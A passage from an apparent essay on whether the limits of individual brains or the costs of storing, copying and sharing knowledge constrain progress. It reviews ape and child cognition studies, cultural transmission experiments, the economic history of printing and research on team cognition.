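|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, rather than a better all-purpose intelligence. The children did better on three physical tasks that involved judging causes without using a tool, so the researchers also mention that the distinctive human ability might instead be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

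The equal scores on physical tasks are weak evidence that human brains have no other advantage. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains were far from mature. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 monkeys did about as well as apes on the tests, so the tests may be too coarse to detect real differences in reasoning.

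### Apes raised among humans

The few apes that have grown up with people show how much of the gap closes when an ape receives some of the same culture. *Great ape enculturation studies* (Berio and Moore, 2023) reviews the best-known cases. The bonobo Kanzi watched people teach his mother to communicate with a board of symbols. Without the same training, he came to use 30 to 40 symbols a day and reportedly understood spoken English about as well as a child of two and a half. He could tell "put the tomato in the oil" from "put some oil in the tomato", but when asked to fetch the tomato and the oil, he typically brought only one.

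Notation can help an ape as well. A chimpanzee called Sheba learned Arabic numerals through years of training and then did simple sums that nobody had taught her. In another task, chimpanzees received whichever amount of food they did not choose. They struggled to pick the smaller amount when they could see the food, but succeeded when numerals replaced the food.

Apes raised by humans copy better than other apes, though less well than children. Subiaul (2016), in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, found that they are good at copying familiar actions and poor at copying new ones, including new ways of using tools. In one comparison, children aged two and a half copied even familiar actions on objects almost twice as accurately as the apes did.

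These studies involve very few animals, and Berio and Moore warn that some had poor controls or exaggerated results. Upbringing clearly explains part of the gap, since apes raised among humans have scored about as well as two-and-a-half-year-olds on some tests. But the children go on to master grammar and arithmetic, which no ape has done. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people acquire even the ability to imitate through culture, while Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, considers it a biological adaptation. If Heyes is right, the origin claim is stronger, but people still need brains that can learn from their culture.

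A culture also needs people who pass on what they know. New Learning Online's *Kanzi Learns Language* quotes the psychologist Merlin Donald, who wrote that the bonobos Kanzi and Panbanisha often tried to show other apes how to do things but usually failed.

Chimpanzees can take at least one step towards cumulative culture. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* (Whiten, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes a group that had to get juice through a folded tube with a valve. One chimpanzee discovered how to unscrew the valve and another how to drink through an open tube, and each learned the other's half by watching. In another experiment, with rewards on four shelves of increasing difficulty, chimpanzees in groups made 4.3 times as many discoveries as chimpanzees working alone, but they rarely built on those discoveries. In a similar test, every group of children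 reached the third shelf, while only a handful of children working alone reached the second.

One reason may be that chimpanzees stick with what already works. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* (O'Madagain and Tomasello, 2022) cites an experiment in which chimpanzees who had learned one solution kept using it after seeing three others use a different one, even when the new one earned more, whereas children switched. If every member of a group behaves like the chimpanzees, the group stops improving once everyone has a solution, however large the group is. O'Madagain and Tomasello suggest that deliberate teaching helped early humans overcome this, because teachers urge people to change methods.

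### How brains and culture could enlarge each other

In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues propose that brains evolved to store and manage learned information, and that in humans brains and culture enlarged each other. They assume that a larger brain has drawbacks but can hold more useful knowledge, which helps an animal survive and reproduce. When there is a lot to learn from others, individuals with larger brains and better social learning have more descendants. Those descendants preserve more knowledge, which makes an even larger brain worth having despite its drawbacks.

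This loop starts only if learners copy accurately enough. To see why, suppose each generation keeps a fraction f of what its parents knew and discovers another 10 units for itself. Knowledge stops growing when losses equal discoveries, at:

Stock of knowledge = 10 ÷ (1 − f)

| Share kept (f) | Stock of knowledge |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| 80% | 50 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 95% | 200 |

If a larger brain needs 60 units of knowledge to outweigh its disadvantages, evolution favours it over a smaller brain only when f is above about 83%.

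These numbers are invented. The real model is more complicated but has a similar threshold. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that animals come to rely more on social learning only if transmission fidelity is high compared with their ability to work things out alone. They describe species that rely on it heavily as on a treadmill, because a fall in fidelity would lead to smaller brains. A better brain could help a culture by discovering more or by losing less. In the simplified calculation, doubling what each generation discovers doubles the final stock, and so does halving what it loses.

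The model can't test whether brains limit culture, because it assumes that nobody can know more than their brain has room for. Muthukrishna and colleagues also expect schooling, longer childhoods and division of labour to keep knowledge growing after brains reach their maximum size.

Reasoning can sometimes make up for inaccurate copying. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, had chains of six people build baskets for carrying rice. Some participants watched earlier ones at work, some received advice from them, and some could only inspect finished baskets and learn how much rice each had carried. The last group copied the choice of materials least faithfully, but their baskets improved about as much as the others. Zwirner and Thornton think these participants worked out how the baskets functioned by reasoning about cause and effect. Advice did make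 baskets sturdier, as one of 50 broke in the chains with advice, compared with 14 of 50 in the chains with only finished baskets to inspect.

### A wheel that got faster

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether a technology can improve without such understanding. Participants in Lille tried to make a four-spoked wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by setting a weight on each spoke at one of 12 positions. The wheel speeds up more easily when the weights are near the hub, and an off-centre balance can give it a better start.

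The participants formed 14 chains of five people. Each person had five tries, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous person's last two settings and their speeds. On the last try, the wheel's time fell from about 29 seconds in the first generation to 25 in the fifth. The best possible time was about 23 seconds. Participants then predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. Although the wheels had improved, the average score did not, at 4.6 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth.

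In another 14 chains, participants also passed on a written theory. The wheels improved at a similar rate. Only six of the 56 people who inherited a theory got one that covered both the hub and the balance. People who inherited a theory about the hub mostly tried balanced wheels. They understood the effect of the hub better than people without a theory did, but understood the effect of balance less well.

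A team in Lyon repeated the experiment because it doubted the test of understanding. As the team explains in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Derex's participants could also answer that two wheels were equally fast, which was never correct. Someone who expected all three answers to be equally common would choose that one about a third of the time, and so could score only six or seven out of ten even with a good understanding of the wheel. The Lyon team removed the option, wrote longer tests and added a group of people who never used the wheel. This time understanding increased along with speed.

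In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues reported a third version, run in Gothenburg with 90 participants, who all passed on both settings and theories. The wheels again became faster. The theories became more accurate over the first four generations, and people with better theories built faster wheels. Scores on the ten-pair test had no clear link with theory accuracy or wheel speed. The researchers concluded that the test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels rather than comparing them.

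Alternatively, the theories may have improved because each person could read and repeat the previous person's theory. Someone can pass on a correct sentence about the hub without being able to apply it to an unfamiliar pair of wheels. The Gothenburg result therefore doesn't prove that better understanding made the wheels faster, though together with the Lyon result it makes the original finding much less secure.

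Even the Lille result doesn't mean that thinking was unnecessary. Four weights with 12 positions each allow 12<sup>4</sup>, or 20,736, different wheels, and a chain had only 25 tries. Rather than searching at random, participants favoured wheels that were balanced or had their weight towards the side that gives a good start, and Derex and colleagues accept that these intuitions sped up the improvement. Högberg and colleagues add that the participants knew some physics from school and set the weights with sliders on a screen, so the experiments are weak evidence of how people made tools before writing.

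*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, an overview of experiments on cultural evolution, concludes that a technology can improve without people understanding it accurately, as long as they selectively copy successful solutions. In the wheel experiments, a timer measured success, but an archer who changes the feathers on an arrow has to judge from a few shots, in varying wind, whether the new arrow is better.

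### Too many planes to copy

More examples to copy can make selective copying harder. Fay and colleagues tested this in their paper-plane experiment, in which 543 students made planes over eight generations. Some students saw one plane from the previous generation, and others saw two or four. They had to look at every plane they were shown, with the same average time per plane. Another group worked alone and made eight planes each.

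| Planes to learn from | Change in flight distance, generation 1 to 8 |
|---|---|
| Only one's own | +1.38 m |
| One | +1.21 m |
| Two | +0.22 m |
| Four | −0.23 m |

The small changes with two and four planes could be due to chance. Students who saw four planes had a better top example to start from than those who saw one, and they copied good planes more closely than bad ones. But the more planes students saw, the less closely their own resembled any of them.

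Fay and colleagues suggest that the extra planes overloaded working memory. They count each plane, with its flight distance and the way to fold it, as at least three chunks. One plane would then fit within the usual limit of three to five chunks, but two would require at least six and four at least twelve. This explanation fits the results well, but nobody measured the students' working memory. Students who saw several planes also made more complicated ones, perhaps by combining designs, and complicated planes are harder to copy.

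Unlike people in the experiments where larger groups did better, these students couldn't ignore the weaker examples, so the experiment doesn't show that large populations are bad for culture. A large population may therefore help only if its members can find the best example without studying all the others.

### Solutions that look right

People also judge a solution by whether it seems likely to work. Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, studied the effect of such judgements with 480 people, who fed nine plants in a virtual field. Blue nutrients cost 2 units, yellow 6 and red 10. The best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, for a total of 18 units. Each participant had six tries and after each one saw a score that included some random variation. The participants were arranged in 40 chains of four generations,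 with three people in each generation. From the second generation on, participants saw the final scores and written advice of three predecessors and chose one to learn from.

The plants were all grey in half the chains and blue, yellow, red, green, purple or orange in the other half, but their colour made no difference to what they needed. With grey plants, scores rose by about 17 points per generation and solutions became cheaper, while neither changed significantly with coloured plants. The most common solution was to match the nutrients to the plants' colours, for example by giving blue and red to a purple plant, which cost about five times as much as the best solution.

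Participants with coloured plants chose whom to copy at least as well as those with grey plants, picking the highest scorer 78% of the time compared with 72%. But they explored less. Only 52% of the solutions they tried were unique, compared with 78% for those with grey plants. If everyone matches colours, the best performer to copy probably does too.

Saral and colleagues compare this to bloodletting and to the old belief that a herb resembling a part of the body can heal it. Their chains had only four generations, and longer ones might have found the cheaper solution. The difference in costs is clearer than the difference in how fast scores rose, which could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 28 points per generation.

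### Whether culture bypasses individual limits

One reading of these experiments is that culture bypasses the limits of individual brains, because people can improve a wheel or inherit a good arrow without knowing why it works. Another is that those limits apply every time someone learns a piece of culture. Both can be true, because a population can know far more than any member understands while its members still determine how fast that knowledge grows and which mistakes survive.

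People's ability to use things they don't understand is weak evidence that brains no longer matter. Saral and colleagues kept group size, payoffs and information about success the same, and changed only how the plants looked. That change stopped solutions from getting cheaper, so a bias in individual minds can determine how a culture develops. The comparisons between children and chimpanzees are less tightly controlled, but suggest that a group's progress also depends on how accurately its members copy and how readily they give up a method that already works.

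Better tools could remove some of these obstacles. A student with a written list of flight distances could ignore three of the four planes and study the best one. A list would be less help to someone feeding coloured plants, because they already saw a score after every try and a list can't contain results for solutions nobody has thought of trying.

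## Writing and printing as historical tests

Writing let societies keep records, and printing let them make cheap copies, while human brains stayed much the same. If the difficulty of storing and copying information had been the main limit on progress, each invention should have sped it up greatly.

### From accounts to arguments

The oldest known writing comes from Uruk, a city in southern Mesopotamia, and dates from about 3300 BC. Most of the early clay tablets found there are accounts of grain, beer, animals and workers. The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat argued that the signs grew out of clay tokens people had used to count goods, though specialists dispute how many signs began this way. The first tablets combined numbers with signs for goods and officials and left out most of the grammar of speech. Scribes began to write down stories and hymns about six or seven centuries later.

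Accounts like these mainly save people from having to remember things, as a shopping list does. The anthropologist Jack Goody argued that writing also made new kinds of criticism possible. In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), he and the literary historian Ian Watt gave an example from Gonja, a state in what is now northern Ghana. Around 1900, British officials wrote down a story in which the state's founder had seven sons, each ruling one of its seven divisions. Sixty years later, two of the divisions had disappeared, and people telling the story said the founder had five sons.

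Written records let people notice when a later account has changed. Goody and Watt argued that readers who can compare two written accounts find contradictions, become more sceptical and look for rules that separate good arguments from bad ones. They thought this helped explain why formal logic and critical history developed in ancient Greece, where the alphabet had made reading easier to learn. Goody later added that people making lists and tables have to make decisions they can avoid in conversation, such as whether to put a tomato with the fruit or the vegetables.

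The idea that writing gave rise to logical and systematic thought faces serious objections. Scribner and Cole found no general improvement in logical reasoning among Vai people who could read but had not gone to school. Mesopotamian and Egyptian scribes wrote for more than two thousand years before Aristotle, so writing alone was not enough to produce formal logic. The historian Geoffrey Lloyd attributed much of the Greek interest in proof to public debate in assemblies and law courts. Writing may not even have been necessary for systematic analysis. Pāṇini's grammar of Sanskrit, from around the fourth century BC, describes the language in about 4,000 compact rules, and scholars still disagree about whether he used writing to compose it.

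Goody later preferred to speak of literacy's "implications" rather than its "consequences", a weaker claim that is easier to defend. A written record lets people make comparisons they couldn't make from memory, but they also need a reason to make them and a habit of arguing about what they find.

### Fifty centuries without sustained growth

Large states can manage without full writing. In the early 1500s the Inka ruled perhaps ten million people in the Andes and kept their accounts on khipus, sets of knotted cords. A knot's position on its cord gives its power of ten, much as a digit's position does in Arabic numerals. Some khipus may also contain names or stories, but nobody has deciphered any. In the West African kingdom of Dahomey, officials kept count of the population with pebbles. These states needed external memory for numbers, but not a script that could record any sentence.

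Sustained growth in income per person began in Britain in the 17th or 18th century, about 5,000 years after the Uruk tablets. Growth of only 0.1% a year over that time would have made people more than 100 times richer, but incomes rose nowhere near that much.

However, income per person is a poor measure of what people knew, because before industrialisation better farming mostly led to larger populations rather than richer ones. The world's population grew from some tens of millions when writing was invented to about a billion in 1800, so useful knowledge must have grown a great deal. But population growth also averaged less than 0.1% a year over that period.

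Someone who thinks information was the main limit can reply that writing never made information easy to get, because few people could read and scribes had to copy every book by hand. Printing is a better test because it lowered the price of a copy within two generations.

### Cheaper books, and more of them

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable type (reusable metal letters) in Mainz around 1450. Book prices had fallen by two-thirds by 1500, according to *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011). They fell much more slowly over the next three centuries, when printing technology hardly changed.

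The price of books before printing is uncertain. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* notes that the English series contains only 32 prices from before 1450, for manuscripts that varied widely in size and quality. English prices may also have dropped around 1350, when paper began to replace parchment.

*The Economic Origins of Modern Science* (Dittmar, 2019) reports that a book often cost a year's wages in 1460 and less than a day's wages by the mid-1500s. It also estimates that prices fell by 2.4% a year, or 1.7% for books of similar length and quality. At 2.4% a year, prices drop by about 90% in a century, far less than the fall from a year's wages to a day's, so the wage comparison probably compares expensive early books with cheap later ones.

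Bibliopolis' *The survival chance of books* puts production before 1501 at 28,000 to 29,000 editions and about 17 million copies, or roughly 600 copies per edition. Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, assumed smaller print runs, rising from 100 to 500 copies over the same period, so their total is lower. They estimate that book production in Western Europe grew by around 1% a year from the sixth century to the eighteenth.

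Book production was already growing before Gutenberg, as universities and towns bought more manuscripts. From the same data, AI Impacts calculated that production doubled every 104 years before the press (about 0.7% a year) and every 43 years after it (about 1.6% a year). The size of the change is uncertain because the manuscript figures depend on many corrections for lost books. Printing clearly sped up the copying of information, but it is harder to tell what else sped up.

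### Cities with and without a press

Jeremiah Dittmar, an economic historian, looked for the answer in city populations, because records of city incomes hardly exist. Growing towns were usually prosperous ones at that time. More people died in them than were born there, so they grew only by attracting migrants. He identified 205 European cities that had a press by 1500 and compared their later growth with that of other cities. He measured growth as:

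Growth = ln(population in 1600 ÷ population in 1500)

The unit is the log point. If a press adds 0.19 log points, the city's population in 1600 is e<sup>0.19</sup>, or 1.21, times what it would have been otherwise. Dittmar's methods gave these results for 1500 to 1600:

| Method | Added growth (log points) | Added population by 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare cities of similar size, location and institutions | 0.19 | 21% |
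| Compare each city's growth before and after 1500 | 0.34 | 40% |
| Use distance from Mainz | 0.58 | 79% |

A city that would have grown from 10,000 people to 13,000 without a printing press would have reached between about 15,700 and 23,200 with one, depending on the estimate.

Part of the spread comes from the choice of cities. The first method used 495 cities, and the second used only the 202 with a population figure for every century since 1300. When Dittmar applied the first method to the smaller group, the estimate rose from 0.19 to about 0.3. The article's abstract states that printing cities grew "60% faster", and his earlier column also gives 60 percentage points for the Mainz method. The 60 is probably 0.58 read directly as a percentage, since the article itself converts 0.58 to 78 percentage points.

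In all of these comparisons, cities that would get a press grew only slightly faster than others before 1500, by a margin that could be due to chance. Their later advantage was much larger among ports, at 1.39 log points, or a population four times as large, though only 16 of the ports in this comparison had presses. Among other cities the advantage was 0.10 log points, too small to distinguish from zero.

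Dittmar thinks this is because merchants had the most use for the new books. Printers produced hundreds of textbooks on interest, exchange rates and the division of profits, starting with the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478. The first printed account of double-entry bookkeeping followed in 1494. If he is right, cheap books helped most where people already had a profitable way to use them.

### Why Mainz matters

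Printers may have chosen cities that were about to grow anyway. To address this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrument, a variable that affected a city's chance of getting a press but did not otherwise affect its growth. Casting type required a precise alloy of lead, tin and antimony, and the method stayed a trade secret. Nearly all the early printers were Germans who had learned it from Gutenberg's circle, and no known printed manual explained it until 1540. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press by 1500.

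The calculation has three steps. When distance from Mainz rose by a factor of 2.7, the chance of having a press fell by 0.06, and growth from 1500 to 1600 fell by 0.03 log points. If distance affected growth only through presses, the effect of one press is:

0.03 ÷ 0.06 = 0.5 log points

With unrounded figures the answer is 0.58. Because the method divides by a small number, small errors in either figure change the answer a lot. The plausible range runs from almost no effect to a tripling of the city's population.

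The method fails if distance from Mainz was linked to growth for reasons other than printing. Dittmar checked whether distance predicted growth between 1400 and 1500, when printing had little time to matter, and found no statistically significant link. But growth fell with distance by an estimated 0.05 log points in that century, more than the 0.03 after printing, and the estimate missed significance only because it was less precise. In an earlier version of his analysis, which compared cities within the same country, distant cities grew faster in that century, though again the difference was not statistically significant. The check therefore doesn't settle whether cities near Mainz were already growing faster.

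Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, raised a broader objection. More than 120 cities had presses by 1480, so distance is unlikely to have kept the technology from anyone by 1500. Nearby places also tend to resemble each other (spatial autocorrelation), so distance from almost anywhere can seem to matter. In Zhao's simulations, an outcome depended entirely on distance from one random point, yet distance from a second, irrelevant point was statistically significant 94% of the time. Kelly, in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, found severe spatial autocorrelation in many studies that link modern outcomes to a place's distant past.

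Dittmar tried replacing Mainz with Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no significant effect for any of them. This is some evidence that Mainz was special. However, the estimate for Paris was −14 log points, which would mean that a press emptied a city, so these tests were too imprecise to be very reassuring.

Religion complicates the interpretation further. Rubin (2015) found that cities in the Holy Roman Empire with a press by 1500 were 19 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560. If Protestantism then changed a city's growth, the press would still be the original cause, but the growth would not measure the value of easier access to technical knowledge. Dittmar found that his results held when he allowed for Protestantism.

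The estimate of about 21% is the most credible of the three because it doesn't depend on Mainz, though it could still reflect printers picking promising cities. Faster growth in some cities also doesn't mean that Europe as a whole grew faster. Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for 18% to 68% of urban growth in the 16th century, but this assumes that printing cities did not draw migrants from other cities.

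### Professors, science and everyday languages

City growth is a poor measure of discovery, which is closer to what the objection to powerful AI is about. Dittmar later collected 8,357 yearly salaries from seven Italian universities. The median professor earned the same as a skilled worker before printing, and came to earn twice as much after presses reached Italy around 1470. Professors of subjects such as astronomy, anatomy and mathematics gained the most, and universities began to devote a larger share of their courses to science.

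The Mainz method doesn't work here, because university cities would have got a press early wherever they were, so the argument depends on timing. Professors' relative pay had been stable, and it rose before the Reformation and before Columbus reached the Americas. Pay for teaching classical literature and rhetoric had been rising before printing, so an existing fashion for science doesn't explain the shift. But many other things changed in Italy in those decades, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule them all out as causes.

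Experts' pay rose as books became cheaper, which suggests that people able to use the books were scarce, as well as information. If only information had been scarce, cheaper books might have made experts less valuable. Dittmar gives a slightly different explanation, that printing made it easier for scholars to become famous, and universities and rulers competed to hire them. The higher salaries may therefore partly reflect reputation rather than skill.

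Many people who could afford books couldn't read the language they were printed in. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2021), in *Language, Knowledge, and Growth*, analysed more than 350,000 titles printed in Europe by 1600. The share in vernaculars, the languages people spoke every day, rose from about 30% in 1500 to almost 60% in 1600, with a sharp increase after the Reformation began in 1517. Vernacular books came from a wider range of authors, including more from poor backgrounds, and covered subjects such as farming and architecture that printers had almost ignored.

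Binzel and her colleagues also found that cities with more vernacular titles grew faster in the 17th century and produced more famous people. Because prosperous cities may simply have printed more, they used the similarity between a city's spoken language and Latin as an instrument for vernacular printing. Printers could adapt a language close to Latin more easily because it could borrow Latin words and grammar. They estimate that an increase from 100 titles (as in Bamberg) to 905 (as in Valencia) raised a city's growth by 17%. The estimate is valid only if similarity to Latin had no other link to growth, such as through trade. If it holds, many capable people had been unable to contribute because they could not read Latin, the language of scholarship.

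### Where the effect is missing

Economists have found no effect of printing in national figures for productivity or income per person. Dittmar notes that Gregory Clark called the effect "unmeasurably small". One reason is that books were a tiny part of the economy. If people had spent 1% of their income on books, a two-thirds fall in price would have saved them about 0.7% of their income over 50 years, far too little to see in 16th-century records. Printing could therefore have been useful without showing up in the figures. But growth on the modern scale would be hard to miss, so its absence counts against the idea that cheap copying led to rapid growth everywhere. Dittmar compares the missing effect to that of computers, which didn't show up in productivity figures until the mid-1990s.

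Much of what printers sold was also non-technical. The historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin estimated that 45% of the books printed before 1501 were religious and only about 10% scientific. Religious books may have helped indirectly by giving more people a reason to learn to read. They also spread the disputes behind Europe's religious wars. The output of German presses fell by roughly 80% during the Thirty Years War (1618 to 1648).

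*The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), by the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, is the best-known argument that printing had a large effect on science. She argued that printing let scholars compare many texts in one room instead of travelling from library to library, and that identical copies let them refer to the same page and correct the same mistakes. Anthony Grafton replied that she had exaggerated the break with manuscript scholarship, since earlier scholars had also collected and compared texts. Adrian Johns argued in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were neither uniform nor reliable. Unauthorised reprints and errors were common, and one English Bible of 1631 omitted "not" from the commandment against adultery. On his account, readers came to trust print because printers, authors and scientific societies spent generations making it trustworthy.

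Competition among printers also affected prices. In an article for LSE, Dittmar and Skipper Seabold report that book prices in a city fell by 25% when one more printing firm opened there. Where one press had a local monopoly, books cost more than the technology required.

East Asia had printing long before Europe. Chinese printers carved whole pages into wooden blocks under the Tang dynasty, and the oldest surviving printed book with a date is a Buddhist text from 868. Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in the 1040s. Korean printers were using metal type by the 13th century, and a Korean book printed with it in 1377 survives. Matteo Ricci, an Italian missionary who lived in China from 1582 until 1610, was struck by how many books there were and how little they cost.

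Song China (960–1279) was probably the most technically advanced society in the world, and printed books helped candidates prepare for its civil service examinations. But sustained growth in income per person did not follow in China or Korea for many centuries. Printing and its uses there also differed from Europe's. Chinese writing needs thousands of characters, so carved blocks were often more practical than movable type. In Korea, the court and Buddhist temples controlled much of the printing, often in small editions, and scholars kept writing in Chinese after the Korean alphabet appeared in the 1440s. There are too few cases to tell which difference mattered most, but cheap copying was clearly not enough by itself to produce sustained growth.

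### What cheap books left to the reader

Printing lowered the price of a book but not the time it takes to read one, so the reader's speed came to matter more, as the engineer's did with the calculator. If a book costs 200 hours' wages and takes seven hours to read, someone who reads twice as fast saves less than 2% of the total hours spent earning the money and reading. If the price falls to seven hours' wages, the faster reader saves a quarter. This counts against the bottleneck claim, which requires the reader's speed to matter less.

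The history of printing suggests that the cost of copying texts held people back. Lowering it brought gains, mostly where merchants, universities or competing printers could exploit it, but these were too slow and uneven for copying to have been the only limit. The record doesn't show what the other limits were, because slow learning, scarce schools, censorship and poor scientific instruments could all have held back progress in the same way. Like other historical comparisons, it also can't measure what better brains would have added.

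Nicolaus Copernicus published his argument that the Earth moves around the Sun in 1543. The historian Owen Gingerich traced about 600 surviving copies of the first two editions of the book, many with notes by the astronomers who had owned them. Yet the historian Robert Westman could identify only ten people who had accepted by 1600 that the Earth really moves. It is unclear whether faster or larger minds with the same book would have seen decades earlier that Copernicus was right, or would still have had to wait for more accurate measurements of the planets and for the telescope.

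## How teams and institutions divide knowledge, and what coordination costs

Printers produce far more than anyone can read, but people can divide the reading. An astronomer doesn't need to learn anatomy if an anatomist already has. If groups could easily combine their members' knowledge, the limits of each brain would matter much less, as the bottleneck claim requires.

### How a navigation team finds its ship

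In the 1980s the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied the sailors who navigate US Navy ships. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, treats the navigation team as a single system that computes where the ship is. Researchers call this distributed cognition, meaning that several people and their tools each do part of one mental task. His main example is a helicopter carrier in San Diego harbour. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe how up to ten people work out its position, usually every three minutes:

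1. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks through an instrument with a compass scale and read off the direction of each.
2. They report the directions over an intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. A plotter uses a tool like a protractor to draw a line on the chart for each direction. The three lines form a small triangle, and the ship is inside it.
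4. Another sailor measures the depth of the water, as a check.
5. The navigator and an assistant interpret the results and give orders to the helmsman.

The sailors on the sides of the ship only have to recognise a landmark and read a number at the right moment. The chart turns three numbers into a position without trigonometry. Nobody on the team is aware of everything going on.

Far from land, one sailor can do all of this alone. Near the shore, a ship moving at 10 knots covers more than 900 metres in three minutes. One person would take too long, so several team members work at once.

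Members of a ship's navigation team can catch one another's mistakes because they know parts of one another's jobs. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation* summarises an article in which Hutchins argued that this overlap keeps the system working when one part fails. A report that Hutchins co-wrote attributes the overlap to how sailors advance through the jobs. Novices begin with the simplest, such as taking sightings, and move up in the order in which information flows, so the plotter has usually done the work of the people who supply the numbers. Sailors therefore spend time learning jobs that others will do.

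On one voyage, a breakdown disabled the main compass as the ship was entering harbour. The sailors could then measure a landmark's direction only relative to the ship's bow, and had to calculate the true direction for the chart:

True direction = direction from the bow + magnetic compass reading + correction for the ship's own magnetism + correction for the gap between magnetic and true north

Doing this separately for three landmarks takes nine additions, while adding the last three terms once and reusing the result takes five. After some chaotic attempts, the team settled into an efficient way of sharing the sums. Hutchins (1991) argued in *Organizing Work by Adaptation* that the sailors had each adjusted to what their own part of the work seemed to require, and that the team was using the new arrangement before any of them understood it.

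A group can therefore do things that no member can do alone, and can find a better method without planning to. But in Hutchins's computer simulations, more communication sometimes made groups perform worse, because members who exchanged views early settled on one interpretation and then ignored evidence against it.

### How strangers combine what they know

Unlike sailors on a ship, most people who depend on each other's knowledge never meet. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that prices let them cooperate anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and a manufacturer on another continent uses less of it without knowing about the mine. The price is quick to read because it shows only that tin is scarce and leaves out nearly everything else, including how to make a can without it.

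Scientists need to communicate more than a single number, so they divide themselves into disciplines. Members of a discipline learn the same terms and methods, which lets them explain a new result to one another in a few pages that outsiders often can't follow. In peer review, an editor asks a few specialists to check a paper, and other readers can then rely on it without repeating all the checking.

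Peer review is laborious and unreliable. Balazs Aczel and colleagues estimated that reviewers spent more than 100 million hours on it in 2020. In 2014 the organisers of the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS had two committees independently judge the same 166 papers, and the committees disagreed about 43 of them. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

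A simulation gives some idea of what people gain by dividing knowledge. Vinicius, Rizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour*, modelled 300 people in 15 groups who made new tools by combining tools that two partners already had. Some could remember every tool, while others kept only the best eight. In half of the scenarios, people also shared new tools, mostly with their families. After 150 rounds, the most advanced tools had reached these stages:

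| | No sharing | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | 3 | 8 |
| Memory for eight tools | 5 | 12 |

Vinicius and colleagues conclude that specialists can divide the learning, so each person needs less memory to sustain a rich culture. Their finding that a smaller memory helped is less persuasive, because the simulated people chose which tools to combine partly at random. Forgetting old tools made them more likely to pick good ones, but someone who could choose well would lose nothing by remembering everything.

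### What it costs to work together

If everyone in a group of n people has to talk to everyone else, the number of pairs is:

Pairs = n(n − 1)/2

Ten people form 45 pairs and 100 people form 4,950, so a group ten times larger has 110 times as many links to maintain. The software engineer Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late project makes it later, partly because of the extra links and partly because someone has to train the newcomers.

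Organisations avoid most of the possible links between their members. If 100 people work in ten teams of ten and only the team leaders talk across teams, they need just 495 links. But a message between ordinary members of different teams passes through two leaders, so it is told three times. If each telling preserves 90% of the content, about 73% reaches the recipient.

Speech is also slow. If ten people share a one-hour meeting equally, each can talk for six minutes, or about 960 words, and the meeting uses ten hours of their combined working time.

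Specialists also have to learn enough about one another's work to ask useful questions. Suppose a subject has ten parts, each of which takes four years to master and six months to understand well enough to talk to a specialist. One person would need 40 years to master all ten, while each member of a team of ten specialists would need only 8.5 years. If the subject grows to 20 parts, each of 20 specialists would need 13.5 years. Dividing the subject spares each person most of the learning, but the amount each has to learn still grows as the subject does.

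### Why people remember less together

People working together can also interfere with one another's thinking. In 1997 Mary Susan Weldon and Krystal Bellinger compared groups of three people who recalled a list together with sets of three who recalled it separately. The groups remembered more than one person did, but less than the three separate people did in total, counting each item once. If each of three people independently remembers half of a 20-word list, their combined lists should contain 17 or 18 different words. Groups that recall a list together usually fall short of such a total, and psychologists have replicated this finding many times.

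The usual explanation is that each person searches memory in their own order, and hearing someone else's words disrupts it. Barbara Basden and colleagues found that the loss disappeared when each member recalled a different part of the list, which supports this explanation.

Shared expertise can help people remember more together than they would separately. Michelle Meade and colleagues asked pairs of people to recall descriptions of flying situations. Expert pilots did better together than separately, while novice pilots and non-pilots did worse. The experts knew how to build on what their partner had just said. Their shared knowledge resembles the overlapping knowledge in Hutchins's navigation team, and both take years of training to develop.

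### Whether groups have a general intelligence

Good organisation may help groups with many kinds of task. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) tested 699 people in groups of two to five on tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for 43% of the variation. It was only weakly related to the members' average IQ, but was higher in groups whose members took turns speaking more equally and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

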